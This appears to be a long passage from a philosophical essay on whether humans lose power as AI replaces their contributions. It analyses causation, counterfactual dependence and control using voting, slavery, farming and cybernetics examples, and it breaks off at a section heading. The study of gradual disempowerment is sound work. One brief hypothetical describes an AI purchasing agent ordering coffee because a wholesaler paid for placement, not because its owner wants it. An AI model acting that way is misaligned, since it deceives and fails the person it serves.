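Even if people did produce an order together, it may be a bad one. The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, another of Nozick's examples, describes families who would be content in a mixed neighbourhood and who move only when too few of their neighbours resemble them. It showed that they can still end up living far more separately than any of them wanted, although their preferences shaped the result at every step. Proof that people had a part in everything would therefore not be enough for a defender of the inputs reply to show that they were better off for it.

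Hayek did not claim that unplanned orders are good in themselves. In 1945 he complained that opponents attributed to him the claim that the system best suited to modern civilisation had grown up "by some miracle". He thought people had stumbled on the price system and built their civilisation on it, and that they might have built a quite different one, perhaps like a colony of termites. In 1964 he added that the pursuit of income makes an order beneficial only if people also follow common rules of morals and law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* similarly says that languages are well adapted to their speakers' needs, but that it would make no sense to call any of them optimally efficient.

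Hayek did think that old rules deserve some trust, because they have survived a process of selection. Groups that happened to have useful rules of conduct did better than other groups and displaced them, so those rules survived even though people had not adopted them with their effects in mind. On this argument, it would be foolish to throw out a rule merely because nobody can say what it is for.

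Some of the sharpest criticism of Hayek's view came from his own side. James Buchanan, a defender of markets and one of the critics discussed in *F. A. Hayek and the Rebirth of Classical Liberalism*, held that nothing in social evolution guarantees efficient institutions. Menger had raised the same doubt long before. Norman Barry's *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order* (1982) presents him as a critic from inside the tradition, who denied that rules are better for being undesigned and thought that common law had often harmed the common good. According to Econlib's *F.A. Hayek*, Hayek conceded that judge-made law may develop in a bad direction, for instance in favour of a ruling elite, and that deliberate legislation may then be the only practical remedy. Barry also notes that Hayek did not think a spontaneous order corrects itself completely, since he wanted a government to enforce its rules.

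The harder problem is that the selection argument, even when it works, establishes only that a group outgrew or outfought its neighbours. Its members need not be happier or healthier. Hayek himself says that practices often spread without recognisably benefiting the individuals who follow them. Assadi's farmers, for example, displaced healthier foragers. Hayek also rejected attempts to derive ethics from evolution, so he could not treat displacement as proof of merit.

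Selection is an even weaker reason to trust inherited rules if AI does the work. Hayek writes that rules helped groups to survive "given the kind of environment in which man lived". In that environment, a group relied on its members in the way that Kulveit and colleagues describe, so one whose rules starved them or drove them away would sooner or later lose out to its neighbours. Where machines do the farming and the fighting, a society could prosper under rules that are bad for its people, and competition with other societies would no longer correct this.

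## Causal contribution: having a part in what happened

Causal contribution is the weakest sense in which people influence outcomes. A person contributes to an outcome if what she did was part of what actually produced it, whether or not the outcome would have been different without her. She need not have wanted the outcome or even known about it. When a machine replaces a tug captain, the captain no longer has a part in moving the barge, even if the barge keeps its course.

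A person can have a part in an outcome that would have happened without her. Under the "but for" test, as lawyers call it, she had a part only if the outcome would not have happened without her. This test works when one person acts alone, but it fails when the causes are redundant, meaning that there are more of them than were needed to produce the outcome. If a committee of eleven elects Mr B unanimously, each member can truthfully say that he would have won without her vote. If that showed that she had no part in his victory, it would show the same for the other ten, and nobody would have elected him.

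Markets and languages are full of redundancy. Coffee would cost the same if any one customer gave it up, and a slang word would still have spread if any one of its speakers had never used it. Under the "but for" test, hardly anyone contributes to a price or a language, so a defender of the inputs reply needs a better test.

### Matches, poisoned tea and broken bottles

The philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed an account of what makes something a cause in 1965. Suppose an arsonist's match starts a forest fire. The match was not enough by itself, because the fire also needed dry wood and oxygen. The three together were enough, but the wood and oxygen would not have been enough without the match. The combination was not necessary, because lightning could have started a fire instead. Mackie would call the match an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition, or an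 INUS condition. The match therefore helped cause the fire even if lightning struck the same forest that night, and the arsonist cannot use the lightning as an excuse.

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a very similar test for the courts, and *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) traces both versions to work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under Wright's test, an event is a cause if it is a Necessary Element of a Sufficient Set (NESS) of events that all actually happened. In the unanimous committee, any set of six votes is just sufficient to elect Mr B, so each vote in the set is necessary to it. Every member's vote belongs to such a set, so all eleven members helped to elect him.

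The NESS test has difficulty with cases where one cause acts before another can take effect. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, discusses an example of Wright's in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots and kills Pamela before the poison can work. Claire did not cause the death, yet the poisoning and the drinking still look like a sufficient set. Wright answers that the poison would have been a cause only if Pamela had been alive when it took effect. Halpern objects that this does not help, because once Pamela has drunk the tea she dies in either case. He thinks the difficulty is that Wright never defines "sufficient".

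Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, tried to remove this vagueness by starting with a model, a list of variables and equations for how each depends on the others. Roughly, they count an event as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it had some of the other facts been different. Each member's vote in the unanimous decision is therefore a cause, because if five other members had switched sides, the result would have been 6–5, and changing that one vote would have reversed it.

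The Halpern-Pearl definition also needs a safeguard, which *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) illustrates with two children who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's aim is just as good, so the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, and by the "but for" test she did not break it. The Halpern-Pearl definition counts her as a cause because the breakage would have depended on her throw if Billy had not thrown. The breakage would also have depended on Billy's throw if Suzy had not thrown, so the definition further requires that the outcome still follow when the steps between cause and effect are put back as they really were. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we suppose that Suzy did not throw and hold that fact fixed, the bottle stays whole, so Billy is not a cause.

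This result depends on the model. If the model includes only the two throws and the broken bottle, and leaves out whose rock hit it, Billy counts as a cause too. Halpern regards this as an advantage, because it turns a quarrel about the word "cause" into an argument about which model describes the world better. Philosophers and computer scientists have published dozens of attempts to improve on the definition. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) compares twelve formal definitions and calls the Halpern-Pearl family by far the most influential.

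Many people could end up in Billy's position. Suppose a radiologist reads every scan in a hospital, but her report always arrives after the doctors have acted on an AI system's reading. She is as competent as ever, and her advice would have led to the same treatment, but she no longer has any part in the patients' care. So people can lose their contribution even if they keep all their skills and the results stay the same.

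### One-sixth of a decision

A person either is or isn't a cause of an outcome, but a member of an 11–0 majority seems less responsible for the result than a member of a 6–5 majority. Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes that would make the outcome depend on that person. In the 11–0 vote, five other members would have to switch before any one member was decisive, so N is 5 and each member's degree is 1/6. In the 6–5 vote, nobody has to switch, so N is 0 and each of the six in the majority has degree 1. The five on the losing side have degree 0. In a 1001–0 vote, each member's degree falls to 1/501.

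These numbers are not shares of the credit, since they add up to 11/6 in the first vote and 6 in the second. Chockler and Halpern also point out that the numbers don't measure moral responsibility, which depends on people's intentions and the alternatives open to them.

Halpern himself calls the measure naive and considers others. One halves a person's responsibility for each change needed, which would give each member of the unanimous committee 1/32. He also worries about blocks of votes. Suppose one voter controls 1,000 votes, which he may split between the candidates, and another controls a single vote. If both support the winner, the second voter's degree of responsibility is 1/2, because changing how the first voter divides his block counts as one change and would make her decisive. Giving the voters different weights would lower her score, but somebody would have to choose the weights.

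The measure is even less suited to detecting a takeover by AI. Suppose AI systems replace ten of the eleven committee members, and all eleven vote for Mr B. The remaining woman's degree of responsibility is still 1/6, the same as when all her colleagues were human. Yet the AI systems could have elected any candidate without her vote. Moon and Boudreaux's count of winning coalitions would show that people could no longer pass a motion by themselves once AI systems held six seats.

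### Why bother to vote?

The philosopher Alvin Goldman used causal contribution to explain why people should vote in large elections, even though a single vote almost never decides the outcome. *Voting for Less than the Best* (Ridge, 2021) cites an estimate that the average American had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election.

In *Why Citizens Should Vote* (1999), Goldman replies that a vote can help to cause a victory without deciding it, just as each member of a firing squad helps to kill the prisoner even if the others would have killed him anyway. He treats votes as forces, much like those in Engels's parallelogram. A vote for the winner pushes towards the result, a vote for the loser pushes against it, and an abstention does neither. As Ridge sets out the argument, a citizen who votes for the better candidate earns some credit if the candidate wins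 and avoids blame if the candidate loses. If she stays at home, she gets no credit for a win and may deserve blame for a loss.

Richard Tuck, a historian of political thought, defends a narrower version, in which the only votes that cause a victory are those that actually bring the candidate up to the number needed to win. In *Voting and Causal Responsibility*, Brennan and Sayre-McCord (2014) consider an election that J wins by 6,000 votes to 3,999. She needed only 4,000, so on Tuck's view each of her supporters has a two-thirds chance of having helped to elect her. Goldman would say that all 6,000 certainly did. Under Chockler and Halpern's formula, each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1/1,001, because 1,000 others would have to switch before one voter became decisive. All three accounts give J's supporters some part in her victory, but they differ greatly on how much, and Goldman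 admitted that he did not know how to divide the credit.

The philosopher Carolina Sartorio doubts that individual voters cause election results. She thinks Goldman wrongly assumes that what is true of a group must be true of its members. If a man offends a performer by not clapping, his failure to bring his hands together causes the offence, but it would be odd to say that his failure to move his left hand does. In her view, a voter shares responsibility for what the voters did together, and their joint action caused the result. The inputs reply can hold up against this objection because it depends only on the claim that people together produced prices, laws and languages.

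### Farm horses and enslaved workers

Horses contributed a great deal to American farming. In 1920 US farms had more than 25 million horses and mules, according to USDA's *Livestock and Livestock Products*, and about 246,000 tractors. By 1954 they had about 4.1 million horses and mules and 4.7 million tractors, according to census figures reported by Southeast AgNet (2026). By 1959 they had fewer than 3 million horses and mules.

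A horse pulling a plough passes the NESS test. The horse, the plough and the ploughman are together enough to get the field ploughed, and the plough and the ploughman are not enough without the horse. Tractors took away most of the horses' contribution, and with it the farmers' reason to breed and feed them, so the number of horses fell sharply. But horses did not lose control over farming, because they had never had a say in what the farm grew or where the profits went.

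Unlike horses, people can understand an economy and try to change it, so slavery in the United States is a better test. Some popular accounts greatly overstate how much enslaved people produced. The historian Edward Baptist wrote that almost half of US economic activity in 1836 came directly or indirectly from the cotton they grew. The economic historian Gavin Wright rejects this figure in *Production by Enslaved Workers and the US GNP* (Journal of the Civil War Era, 2024), because Baptist counted inputs as well as outputs and added items that do not belong in national product.

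Gavin Wright prefers an estimate by Paul Rhode, who added up the value of crops, land improvements, home production and domestic service. Rhode found that enslaved people's share of national output about matched their share of the population, which was roughly 12% in 1860. Slaveholders forced women into the fields and set children to work before their teens, which raised the total, but farming and domestic service produced less value per worker than other work did. In *The contribution of enslaved workers to output and growth*, Stelzner and Beckert (2024) reached a similar result with a different method, based on the prices of enslaved people. They also credit enslaved workers with between 12.49% and 18% of the growth in US output per person from 1839 to 1859. Enslaved people's share of output must have been much higher in South Carolina and Mississippi, where they made up most of the population.

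These workers contributed a great deal to an economy whose laws gave them almost no say in it. They had some influence because their owners depended on their work, but the size of the cotton crop is not a measure of their power.

Emancipation shows that a change in what people contribute is a poor guide to whether they have gained or lost power. According to Chicago Booth's *Emancipation May Have Generated the Largest Economic Gains in US History*, several studies estimate that southern agricultural output fell by a third between 1860 and 1880. The war presumably explains some of the fall, but many freed people also worked fewer hours in the fields than their owners had forced them to. They contributed less to the crop while gaining power over their own lives. Output in the whole economy need not fall when slavery ends, and Allen, Chen and Naidu (2025) calculate that it rises by 9.1% as formerly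 enslaved workers leave farming and move north.

The broadest definitions of disempowerment include too much, because they cover any loss of human causal influence. A freed woman who left a cotton plantation lost her influence over the harvest, but it would be absurd to call her disempowered for that reason. A definition has to consider what a person had influence over and what she gained in exchange for losing it.

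*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) offers a more careful definition based on empowerment, which is the mutual information between a person's actions and what happens next, or roughly how much an observer could learn about the result from the person's choice. Suppose a farmer is equally likely to open or shut a gate, and the sheep always end up in the field she chooses. Her choice carries one bit of information about where they are. If a robot assistant starts resetting the gate regardless of her choice, the sheep may still end up in either field, but her choice carries no information about which. A measure that recorded only which results were possible would miss this change.

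This kind of influence requires more than causal contribution. A member of the unanimous committee helped to cause the result, but with the other ten votes fixed, she had no influence of this kind over it. Losing a redundant part therefore does not count as disempowerment under this definition. But a fall in the measure can still be harmless, for example if the farmer bought the robot to save herself the trouble and can switch it off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* allows for such cases, noting that people who delegate may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Kulveit and colleagues also require more than lost contribution to call people disempowered.

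Contribution is therefore something real that people can lose to machines, but losing it does not by itself show that people have lost power. To show a loss of power, a defender needs further evidence, for example that people's wishes no longer affect the result or that people can no longer refuse.

### Making history without shaping it

A defender could also reply that having a part in history matters in itself, even for people who have no power over where it goes. Brennan and Sayre-McCord, who criticise Goldman's argument, describe the appeal of this view well. People often want a good thing to happen and also want to bring it about themselves. A man wants his partner to enjoy herself, and he would like to be the reason she does. Scholars want their subject to advance, preferably through papers they wrote. A new dean wants to leave her mark on the university, sometimes whether or not her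 changes improve it.

The usual objection is that acting on this wish leads people to make bad choices. Brennan and Sayre-McCord imagine a coastguard station with seven people on duty and two boats in distress, one carrying 140 people and the other one. The large rescue boat needs a crew of six and the small one a crew of one. If all seven join the bigger rescue because they want a part in it, the person in the other boat drowns.

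*Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions* (2015) goes further, with a case in which a demon will destroy the world unless at least 50 people vote against it, but will torture a puppy for each vote against. You can see that 50 people have already voted against. A 51st vote would give you a part in saving the world, and by Chockler and Halpern's formula your degree of responsibility would be 1/2. Still, you should obviously not cast it, and the post argues that even the loss of a lollipop would be reason enough to abstain. So if the value of a contribution is at all proportional to the value of the outcome, an unnecessary contribution must be worth almost nothing.

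The defender's best answer is to deny that the value is proportional. A woman who sings in a choir of two hundred values having sung in the concert, not a fraction of what it is worth to the audience. If a perfect recording replaced the choir, the audience would hear the same music, but the two hundred singers would have lost something. Similarly, English speakers have made their language together, though hardly any has noticeably changed it. If AI systems coined all the new words and people merely picked them up, people would no longer be making the language they use.

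The argument over slavery and national output gives this answer some support. Historians would hardly argue about who produced the wealth of the United States if having produced it did not matter, and crediting enslaved people with their work matters more because they had no say over that wealth. But the same history shows that a part in something is not always worth keeping. Unlike the singer who chose to join her choir, the people who left the cotton fields had never been given a choice about their part.

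## Counterfactual dependence: would the outcome differ if people wanted something else?

An outcome counterfactually depends on what people do or want if it would have been different had they acted or wanted differently. If an enslaved woman who picked cotton had not worked, the crop would have been smaller, but if she had wanted to grow beans instead, her owner would still have planted cotton. The crop therefore depended on her labour but not on her wants. A defender of the inputs reply who thinks people had some say in how things went, and did not merely supply the effort, has to find outcomes that depended on what people wanted.

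The usual definition of counterfactual dependence comes from *Causation*, by the philosopher David Lewis (1973). Lewis takes two sets of alternatives, such as the possible air pressures at some moment and the possible readings of a barometer. The reading depends on the pressure if each pressure would have come with a different reading. A barometer whose needle has stuck at "fair" is right on every fine day, but it would have shown the same thing in a storm. To work out what the barometer would have shown at another pressure, Lewis considers the possible situations with that pressure that are most like the real one.

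In Lewis's view, control requires that what happens depends on what I do, and that what I do depends on what I want to happen, both over a fairly wide range of alternatives. The second dependence fails for a bank clerk with a gun to her head. She can open the safe or leave it shut, so the robbers' success depends on what she does, but she will open it whether or not she wants them to have the money. The first fails for a football fan who wears his lucky scarf because he wants his team to win, since the scarf has no effect on the result.

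"If people had wanted something else" is vague until we say what stays the same. Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, points out that when we imagine Caesar in command in the Korean War, we can keep either his own military knowledge or the weapons of that war. For questions about causes, Lewis keeps earlier history as it was. So to ask whether the coffee trade depends on what customers want, we leave the farms, the ships and last year's advertising alone, change only what customers want, and see what follows.

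### A hundred and one voters

Suppose that 101 people vote on whether their town should build a bridge, and the majority wins. Each of them is as likely to want the bridge as not, independently of the others, and votes for what she wants. One of them, Ann, decides the result only if the other 100 split evenly. They can vote in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, and the share of those that are even splits is

C(100, 50) / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.08,

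where C(100, 50) is the number of ways to pick 50 people out of 100. If Ann votes for the bridge, it has a 54% chance of passing, and if she votes against it, 46%. The result hardly depends on her.

The outcome depends completely on the electorate. If all 101 voters had wanted the opposite, the opposite would have happened every time. The winning side leads by eight votes on average, so four or five people could typically have reversed the result by changing their minds. If each voter's chance of wanting the bridge rose from 50% to 60%, the bridge's chance of passing would rise from 50% to about 98%.

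If the mayor instead ignores the votes and tosses a coin, the bridge still passes half the time, so the long-run record of results looks the same as before. But the majority, which always used to get its way, now gets it half the time, and what anyone wants no longer affects the result.

Ann's 0.08 is her Banzhaf measure, a standard index of voting power that measures how often a voter would be decisive if every combination of the other votes were equally likely. Multiplying it by the 101 voters gives 8, which is also the average lead of the winning side. The two match because, as Ruff and Pukelsheim explain, under the Banzhaf assumptions a voting rule's "sensitivity", the sum of all the voters' individual influence, equals the average number of satisfied voters minus the average number of dissatisfied ones. They also show that majority rule maximizes this margin and that a unanimity rule,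 under which the bridge would practically never pass, minimizes it.

Ann's 8% chance of being decisive assumes that the others vote as if by tossing a coin, which real voters do not do. If each of them had a 60% chance of wanting the bridge, her chance would fall to about 1%. Kirsch (2017), in *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems*, stresses that decisiveness depends on how votes are correlated as well as on the voting rule. Kaniovski (2007), in *The Exact Bias of the Banzhaf Measure of Power*, finds that the measure can be substantially wrong when votes are neither evenly balanced nor independent. If people voted at random, each voter in an electorate a hundred times as large would have a tenth of the chance of being decisive. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested this prediction against American and European election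 results and rejected it. They found that the chance falls roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the electorate, which would leave each voter with about a hundredth of the chance.

None of this weakens the outcome's dependence on the electorate as a whole. In a town where everybody always agrees, no voter is ever decisive, yet the result follows everybody's wishes. Similarly, the price of coffee depends on coffee drinkers as a group, even though no single drinker affects it. The inputs reply needs only this collective dependence, but no individual can use it. Four or five voters could have reversed the vote on the bridge, but they couldn't have known that before the count.

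### Getting your way through other people

In Lewis's account of control, a person's wants affect the outcome through what she does. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen thought liberty did not require this step. *Liberty as Control* (1982) is one of the papers in which he distinguished direct liberty, where a person's own choice settles the matter, from indirect liberty, where other people bring about what she would have chosen. His example, which Pettit retells in *Capability and Freedom* (2001), is an unconscious patient who would have refused a certain treatment. Her doctors think she is less likely to recover without it, but they respect her wishes. What happens to her depends on what she wants, even though she does nothing. Sen concludes that it is "inadequate" to think about liberty only in terms of who is exercising control. The café owner who leaves her purchasing to an AI agent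 also has indirect liberty if the agent orders what she would have ordered.

The political philosopher Philip Pettit accepts indirect liberty but insists that it takes more than satisfaction. People must get what they want because they want it, so that they would get something else if they wanted something else. If satisfaction were enough, a man who will stay in prison whatever he wants could make himself free by coming to prefer his cell. In *Freedom of Choice*, Sen (1987) makes a related complaint about standard consumer theory, which judges a set of options by the best one in it. If a café dropped every drink except the flat white, the theory would count a customer who always ordered flat whites as no worse off. Sen argues that she can still have lost some freedom.

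By this test, the café owner's satisfaction is weak evidence that her agent is serving her. She may want Colombian coffee, while the agent buys it because the wholesaler has paid for the placement. A better check would be to tell the agent that she now wants Ethiopian coffee and see what arrives. To find out which parts of a complicated machine are connected, Lewis similarly recommends wiggling one part and seeing what else wiggles. This is harder to do with an economy, because nobody can change what millions of people want and keep everything else the same.

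*Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) sets out the political theorist Brian Barry's distinction between luck and decisiveness. Luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness is how much that probability rises if you do try. For example, if Ann stays at home instead of voting and a coin settles any tie, she gets her way half the time, which is her luck. Voting adds four percentage points, which is her decisiveness. The more opposition an actor could overcome, the more power it has. On this view, if Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful.

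Keith Dowding, who developed Barry's idea, argued that some groups are systematically lucky. Society works in such a way that capitalists get much of what they want from governments without having to act. Lukes and Haglund object that if capitalists keep getting what they want, this is not plausibly luck. A government's electoral prospects depend heavily on how capitalists behave, so capitalists constrain politicians just by going about their ordinary business. This point usefully corrects the inputs reply, since most people who affect a price or a language are not trying to. A shopper with money to spend influences what the shop orders even if she is thinking only about her dinner. Effort is therefore a poor test of influence, and it is better to ask what would have happened if people had wanted something different.

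Pettit adds a second demand, that a person's wishes should prevail without depending on anyone's favour. A servant whose kind master always lets him do as he likes can have whatever he might want, but only until the master's mood changes. Begon (2015), in *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being*, applies a similar standard to Sen's case of two disabled women who can both go out whenever they please. One is helped by volunteers acting from goodwill, and the other has servants who must obey her. Unlike Sen, Begon distinguishes the two, because the volunteers' goodwill may run out and the woman may have to court it. She remarks in a footnote that machines could do the servants' job.

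A machine that has to obey its owner would meet Pettit's standard, but one that merely happens to be benevolent would leave its owner in the same position as the woman with the volunteers. The standard also gives a reason to value implicit alignment, because a coffee grower who needs a customer's money would still need it if the customer came to want something he disliked.

### A measure with no place for wants

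The measure called empowerment, which falls when a robot starts to reset a farmer's gate, goes back to Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005). They treat an agent's actions as messages sent down a noisy line and its later sensations as messages received at the other end. Empowerment is the capacity of that line:

E = max I(A; S).

Here A is a sequence of actions, S is what the agent senses afterwards, and I(A; S) is the information, in bits, that S gives about A. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. Someone with four buttons that each light a different lamp has two bits of empowerment, because two yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one lamp in four. Her empowerment would be zero if all the buttons lit the same lamp.

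The measure distinguishes one voter's influence from that of all the voters together. If the others vote at random, the line from Ann's vote to the result has a capacity of less than 0.005 bits, while the line from all 101 votes has a capacity of one bit, the most a yes-or-no result can carry.

The formula, however, leaves out what the agent wants. Klyubin and colleagues point out that an animal living in total darkness would score for being able to make a flash it could see, even if the flash was useless. A prisoner with four buttons that each light a different lamp scores two bits, though he only wants the door to open. Sen's unconscious patient scores zero, though her treatment follows her wishes exactly. The formula also assumes that the agent is free to carry out any sequence of actions, so leaving the safe shut counts as an option for the bank clerk despite the gun.

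So empowerment measures how far outcomes depend on actions, which is the first half of Lewis's double dependence, but not how far actions depend on wants, which is the second. It measures even the first half incompletely, because it counts only effects that the agent can perceive. When the cannery owner moves her plums into glass jars, she slightly affects the world price of tin, but she could never detect the effect, so it adds nothing to her empowerment score.

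### If competition settles the matter anyway

Garfinkel's observation that nobody chose farming challenges the claim that human wants ever mattered. If farming societies would have outgrown and displaced foragers whatever anybody wanted, the spread of farming did not depend on human wants, and AI cannot take away a dependence that never existed. He also doubts that a change in wants led people to farm. He says they did not start farming because they had become less egalitarian or more willing to tolerate disease, and where their values did change, the change seems to have followed largely from technology and economics.

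The bridge vote helps to show how strong this objection is. Suppose that 101 tribes each decide independently whether to farm, and that a single farming tribe will eventually displace all the others. Foraging then survives only if every tribe refuses. If each tribe is 95% certain to refuse, the chance that all of them do is 0.95¹⁰¹, or about 0.6%, so farming can spread even when nearly everyone wants to keep foraging. Competition has in effect replaced majority rule with a rule under which one vote for farming is enough. Strictly speaking, the outcome still depends on what people want, since it would have been different if all 101 tribes had refused, but this dependence is of almost no use to them if it requires everyone to agree.

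The defender first replies that "the spread of farming" is a coarse description of what happened. In Lewis's example, if Socrates had fled Athens and a lion had eaten him, there would still have been a death of Socrates, but not the one that actually occurred. Likewise, very different histories could all have included a spread of farming. Competition may have made one of them nearly certain without determining which crops people grew, which gods they thanked for the harvest, or how long the foragers in the hills held out.

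Timing matters for the same reason. The outlaw Ned Kelly would have died eventually even if nobody had hanged him, but Lewis still counts the hanging as a cause of his death, because without it he would have died at a different time and in a different way. Lewis's later theory therefore considers how changes in the possible causes of an event would change whether, when and how it happens. If the people of one valley kept farming out for three hundred years because they disliked it, about twelve generations went on foraging, and if Assadi is right about early farmers, they were better fed and healthier for it. Those three hundred years are important even though farming eventually spread there, just as it is important to postpone a death by forty years even though the person will still die.

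A reader of Garfinkel's post offered a case involving more people. For centuries, far more people have been vegetarian in India than in China, and the gap remains even in comparison with southern China, where the climate and crops are more like India's. Since factory farming may be one of the largest sources of suffering that humans cause, the reader thought this difference too large to be negligible. Garfinkel agreed that such cultural variation can be important and lasting, and added that Europe has been mostly Christian and the Middle East mostly Muslim for more than a thousand years. He still thinks that technology and economics matter more over long enough periods. His rough guess is that if technology and the economy had not changed, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed from that of 10,000 BC less than half as much as it did.

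Diet is a good example for the defender because what people want affects it so directly. If Indians had wanted meat as much as their neighbours did, many would have bought it and farmers would have raised more animals. Variation alone would not show that an outcome depends on what people want. Neighbouring towns often pronounce a vowel differently, so competition has not forced one pronunciation on them, but hardly anyone wanted the vowel to end up where it did. Garfinkel calls the variation in culture "quasi-random", and random drift may explain much of how Indian vegetarianism began, even though what Indians eat in a given year depends on what they want.

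A defender could also win the argument too easily by counting every detail, since everything would then depend on everything. Lewis mentions that the gravity of a distant planet makes a minute difference to how a thrown rock breaks a bottle, and he thinks we may ignore such differences because they are negligible. If a defender answered Garfinkel by pointing out that farmers had chosen the patterns on their pots, we could ignore that difference for the same reason. She needs differences that people have reason to care about, such as what they eat, whom they may marry and how many hours they work.

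Garfinkel's own comments allow for this. He says that people in the film *The Matrix*, whom machines keep in a simulation, may not have much less control over the long-run future than hunter-gatherers had twenty thousand years ago, but certainly have much less control over their own lives. Someone can accept everything he says about farming and still fear that even the most powerful people may end up with unusually little influence over their own lives or the world around them, which is one of the ways he suggests restating the worry about AI.

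His objection still holds against larger claims. If competition settles which kinds of society survive over thousands of years, people's wants did not determine the broad direction of history, and a defender should not count that direction among the things AI would take away. Competition may also decide whether AI spreads, whatever people want. But over shorter periods and at a smaller scale, outcomes do depend on what people want, and people can lose that influence. If Assadi is right that competition has been unusually weak in recent centuries, they have more of it to lose now than they did for most of history. A defender still has to show that AI would remove this influence too, so that people's diets and working hours in an AI-run economy would depend as little on their wishes as the spread of farming did on the foragers'.

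## Steering: setting a goal and correcting towards it

Someone steers an outcome if she sets a goal for it, watches what happens, and makes corrections towards the goal. A woman driving to her sister's house does this when she sees that the bridge is closed and heads for the next one. Steering an outcome takes more than influencing it. The price of coffee depends on what coffee drinkers want, but none of them is trying to bring it to a particular level.

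The incoherence objection is about steering, so it matters what steering requires. Chin and colleagues complain that writers who warn about losing control of AI rarely explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and then reliably achieve them. The goal must not be something that would happen anyway, so nobody controls whether the sun rises tomorrow. Success by luck doesn't count either, so a man who sets out to win the lottery and wins was not in control.

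### What a thermostat lacks

Chin and colleagues think control has four requirements. Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and change them when they fail or stop being worth pursuing. She needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough different responses for the situations that may come up. If other people or devices do part of the work, their goals must fit hers well enough.

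An office thermostat runs this feedback loop. It measures 18 degrees, compares this with its setting of 20, turns on the heating and measures again. But a person chose the setting, and the thermostat cannot change it to 19. Chin and colleagues therefore say that the person who set it is in control of the temperature, and that the thermostat is the system she uses.

The same reasoning applies to delegation. The managers of a delivery company don't drive its trucks, but they can get parcels delivered on time by choosing the routes and paying drivers a bonus for punctuality. People can likewise use an AI system without directing each step and remain in control of what they care about. They can also lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, if fake evidence made with AI swamps the courts, judges become less able to find out what happened, even though no AI has taken over their job.

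The third requirement comes from W. Ross Ashby, an early theorist of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. His law of requisite variety is roughly that a controller needs as many different responses as there are disturbances to counteract. If a heater is too weak for a blizzard, no thermostat can keep the room warm during one. Even a powerful heater doesn't help much if its thermostat takes a reading only once a year.

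Suppose there are eight kinds of weather, and each would leave the room at a different temperature. A heater with two settings can at best make the four coldest kinds of weather feel like the four warmest, so the room still has four possible temperatures. To hold it at one temperature, the heater needs eight settings. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the general formula:

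V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K.

Here V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) that of the responses and V(E) that of the results, all in bits, and K is the variety that passive protection absorbs. Eight kinds of weather are three bits and two settings are one, which leaves two bits, or four temperatures. If thick walls absorb another bit, only two temperatures remain. People often quote the law without K, but Principia Cybernetica Web notes that this version is not true in general. For example, a bacterium can only increase or decrease its random movement, yet it finds food and avoids poisons in complicated surroundings.

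Chin and colleagues illustrate a shortage of variety with the payments company Klarna, which replaced much of its customer service with an AI assistant. The assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month and typically took under two minutes, while a human agent took eleven. But service on unusual cases got much worse, and Klarna went back to hiring people.

The law helps to explain why nobody has steered humanity's course. A world government would face far more kinds of disturbance than its officials could answer themselves. It could delegate, but Chin and colleagues note that the discretion that lets a truck driver cope with more situations also lets the driver do more things the company doesn't want. Hayek gave a similar reason for leaving decisions with the man on the spot. But the law doesn't prove that steering the whole is impossible, since a shepherd with a dog can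 move a flock across a hill without controlling each sheep.

### Is humanity in control of anything?

Chin and colleagues also apply their framework to humanity as a whole. They concede to the critics that nobody designed a control loop for humanity, and that its goals emerge from billions of people and countless institutions through markets, culture and competition between ideas. They still conclude that humanity can have control, meaning a collective capacity to set and change the goals that determine its future. People could lose this capacity gradually, as the warning describes, and in extreme cases permanently.

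One of their examples of humanity setting goals is the spread of Christianity in third-century Rome. During the Plague of Cyprian, Christians nursed the sick while pagans left them to die, and the religion grew as people saw the results. This seems closer to the selection Garfinkel describes than to steering, because nobody set a goal for Roman society and corrected towards it. The United Nations' Millennium Development Goals and the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases are better examples, since governments wrote down their goals. But world emissions kept rising after Kyoto, so setting a goal was not enough to control them.

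Goals that nobody set raise another difficulty. Chin and colleagues allow an observer to infer a group's goal from its behaviour, so that mathematics as a field can aim to discover truths even though no one gave it that aim. If we inferred humanity's goals from everything it reliably brings about, a warmer planet would be one of them, and humanity would hardly ever fail. Chin and colleagues avoid this by supposing that humanity aims at its own betterment and treating wars as lapses, but then the observer has supplied the goal instead of inferring it from behaviour. Their ozone example doesn't have this problem, because governments agreed on what they wanted and could measure whether they were getting it.

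Some theorists doubt that anyone controls a social system. Watson and Brezovec wrote in 2025 that outsiders can only "perturb" such a system. They recommended "attunement", which means learning how the system works and shaping its conditions. Chin and colleagues reply that attunement is very close to what they call control. If someone can get what she wants by shaping conditions, it hardly matters that she can't give orders.

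Their discussion of variety is more useful to a defender of the inputs reply, because it concerns something people could lose without ever having steered. They argue that civilisation has been resilient because its many peoples and institutions made different mistakes at different times. This protection came from people thinking separately, without anyone designing it. By late 2025, three companies supplied an estimated 88% of the large language models that businesses use through programming interfaces. If decision-makers everywhere rely on a few similar models, they may all make the same mistake at once.

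### Waving at traffic

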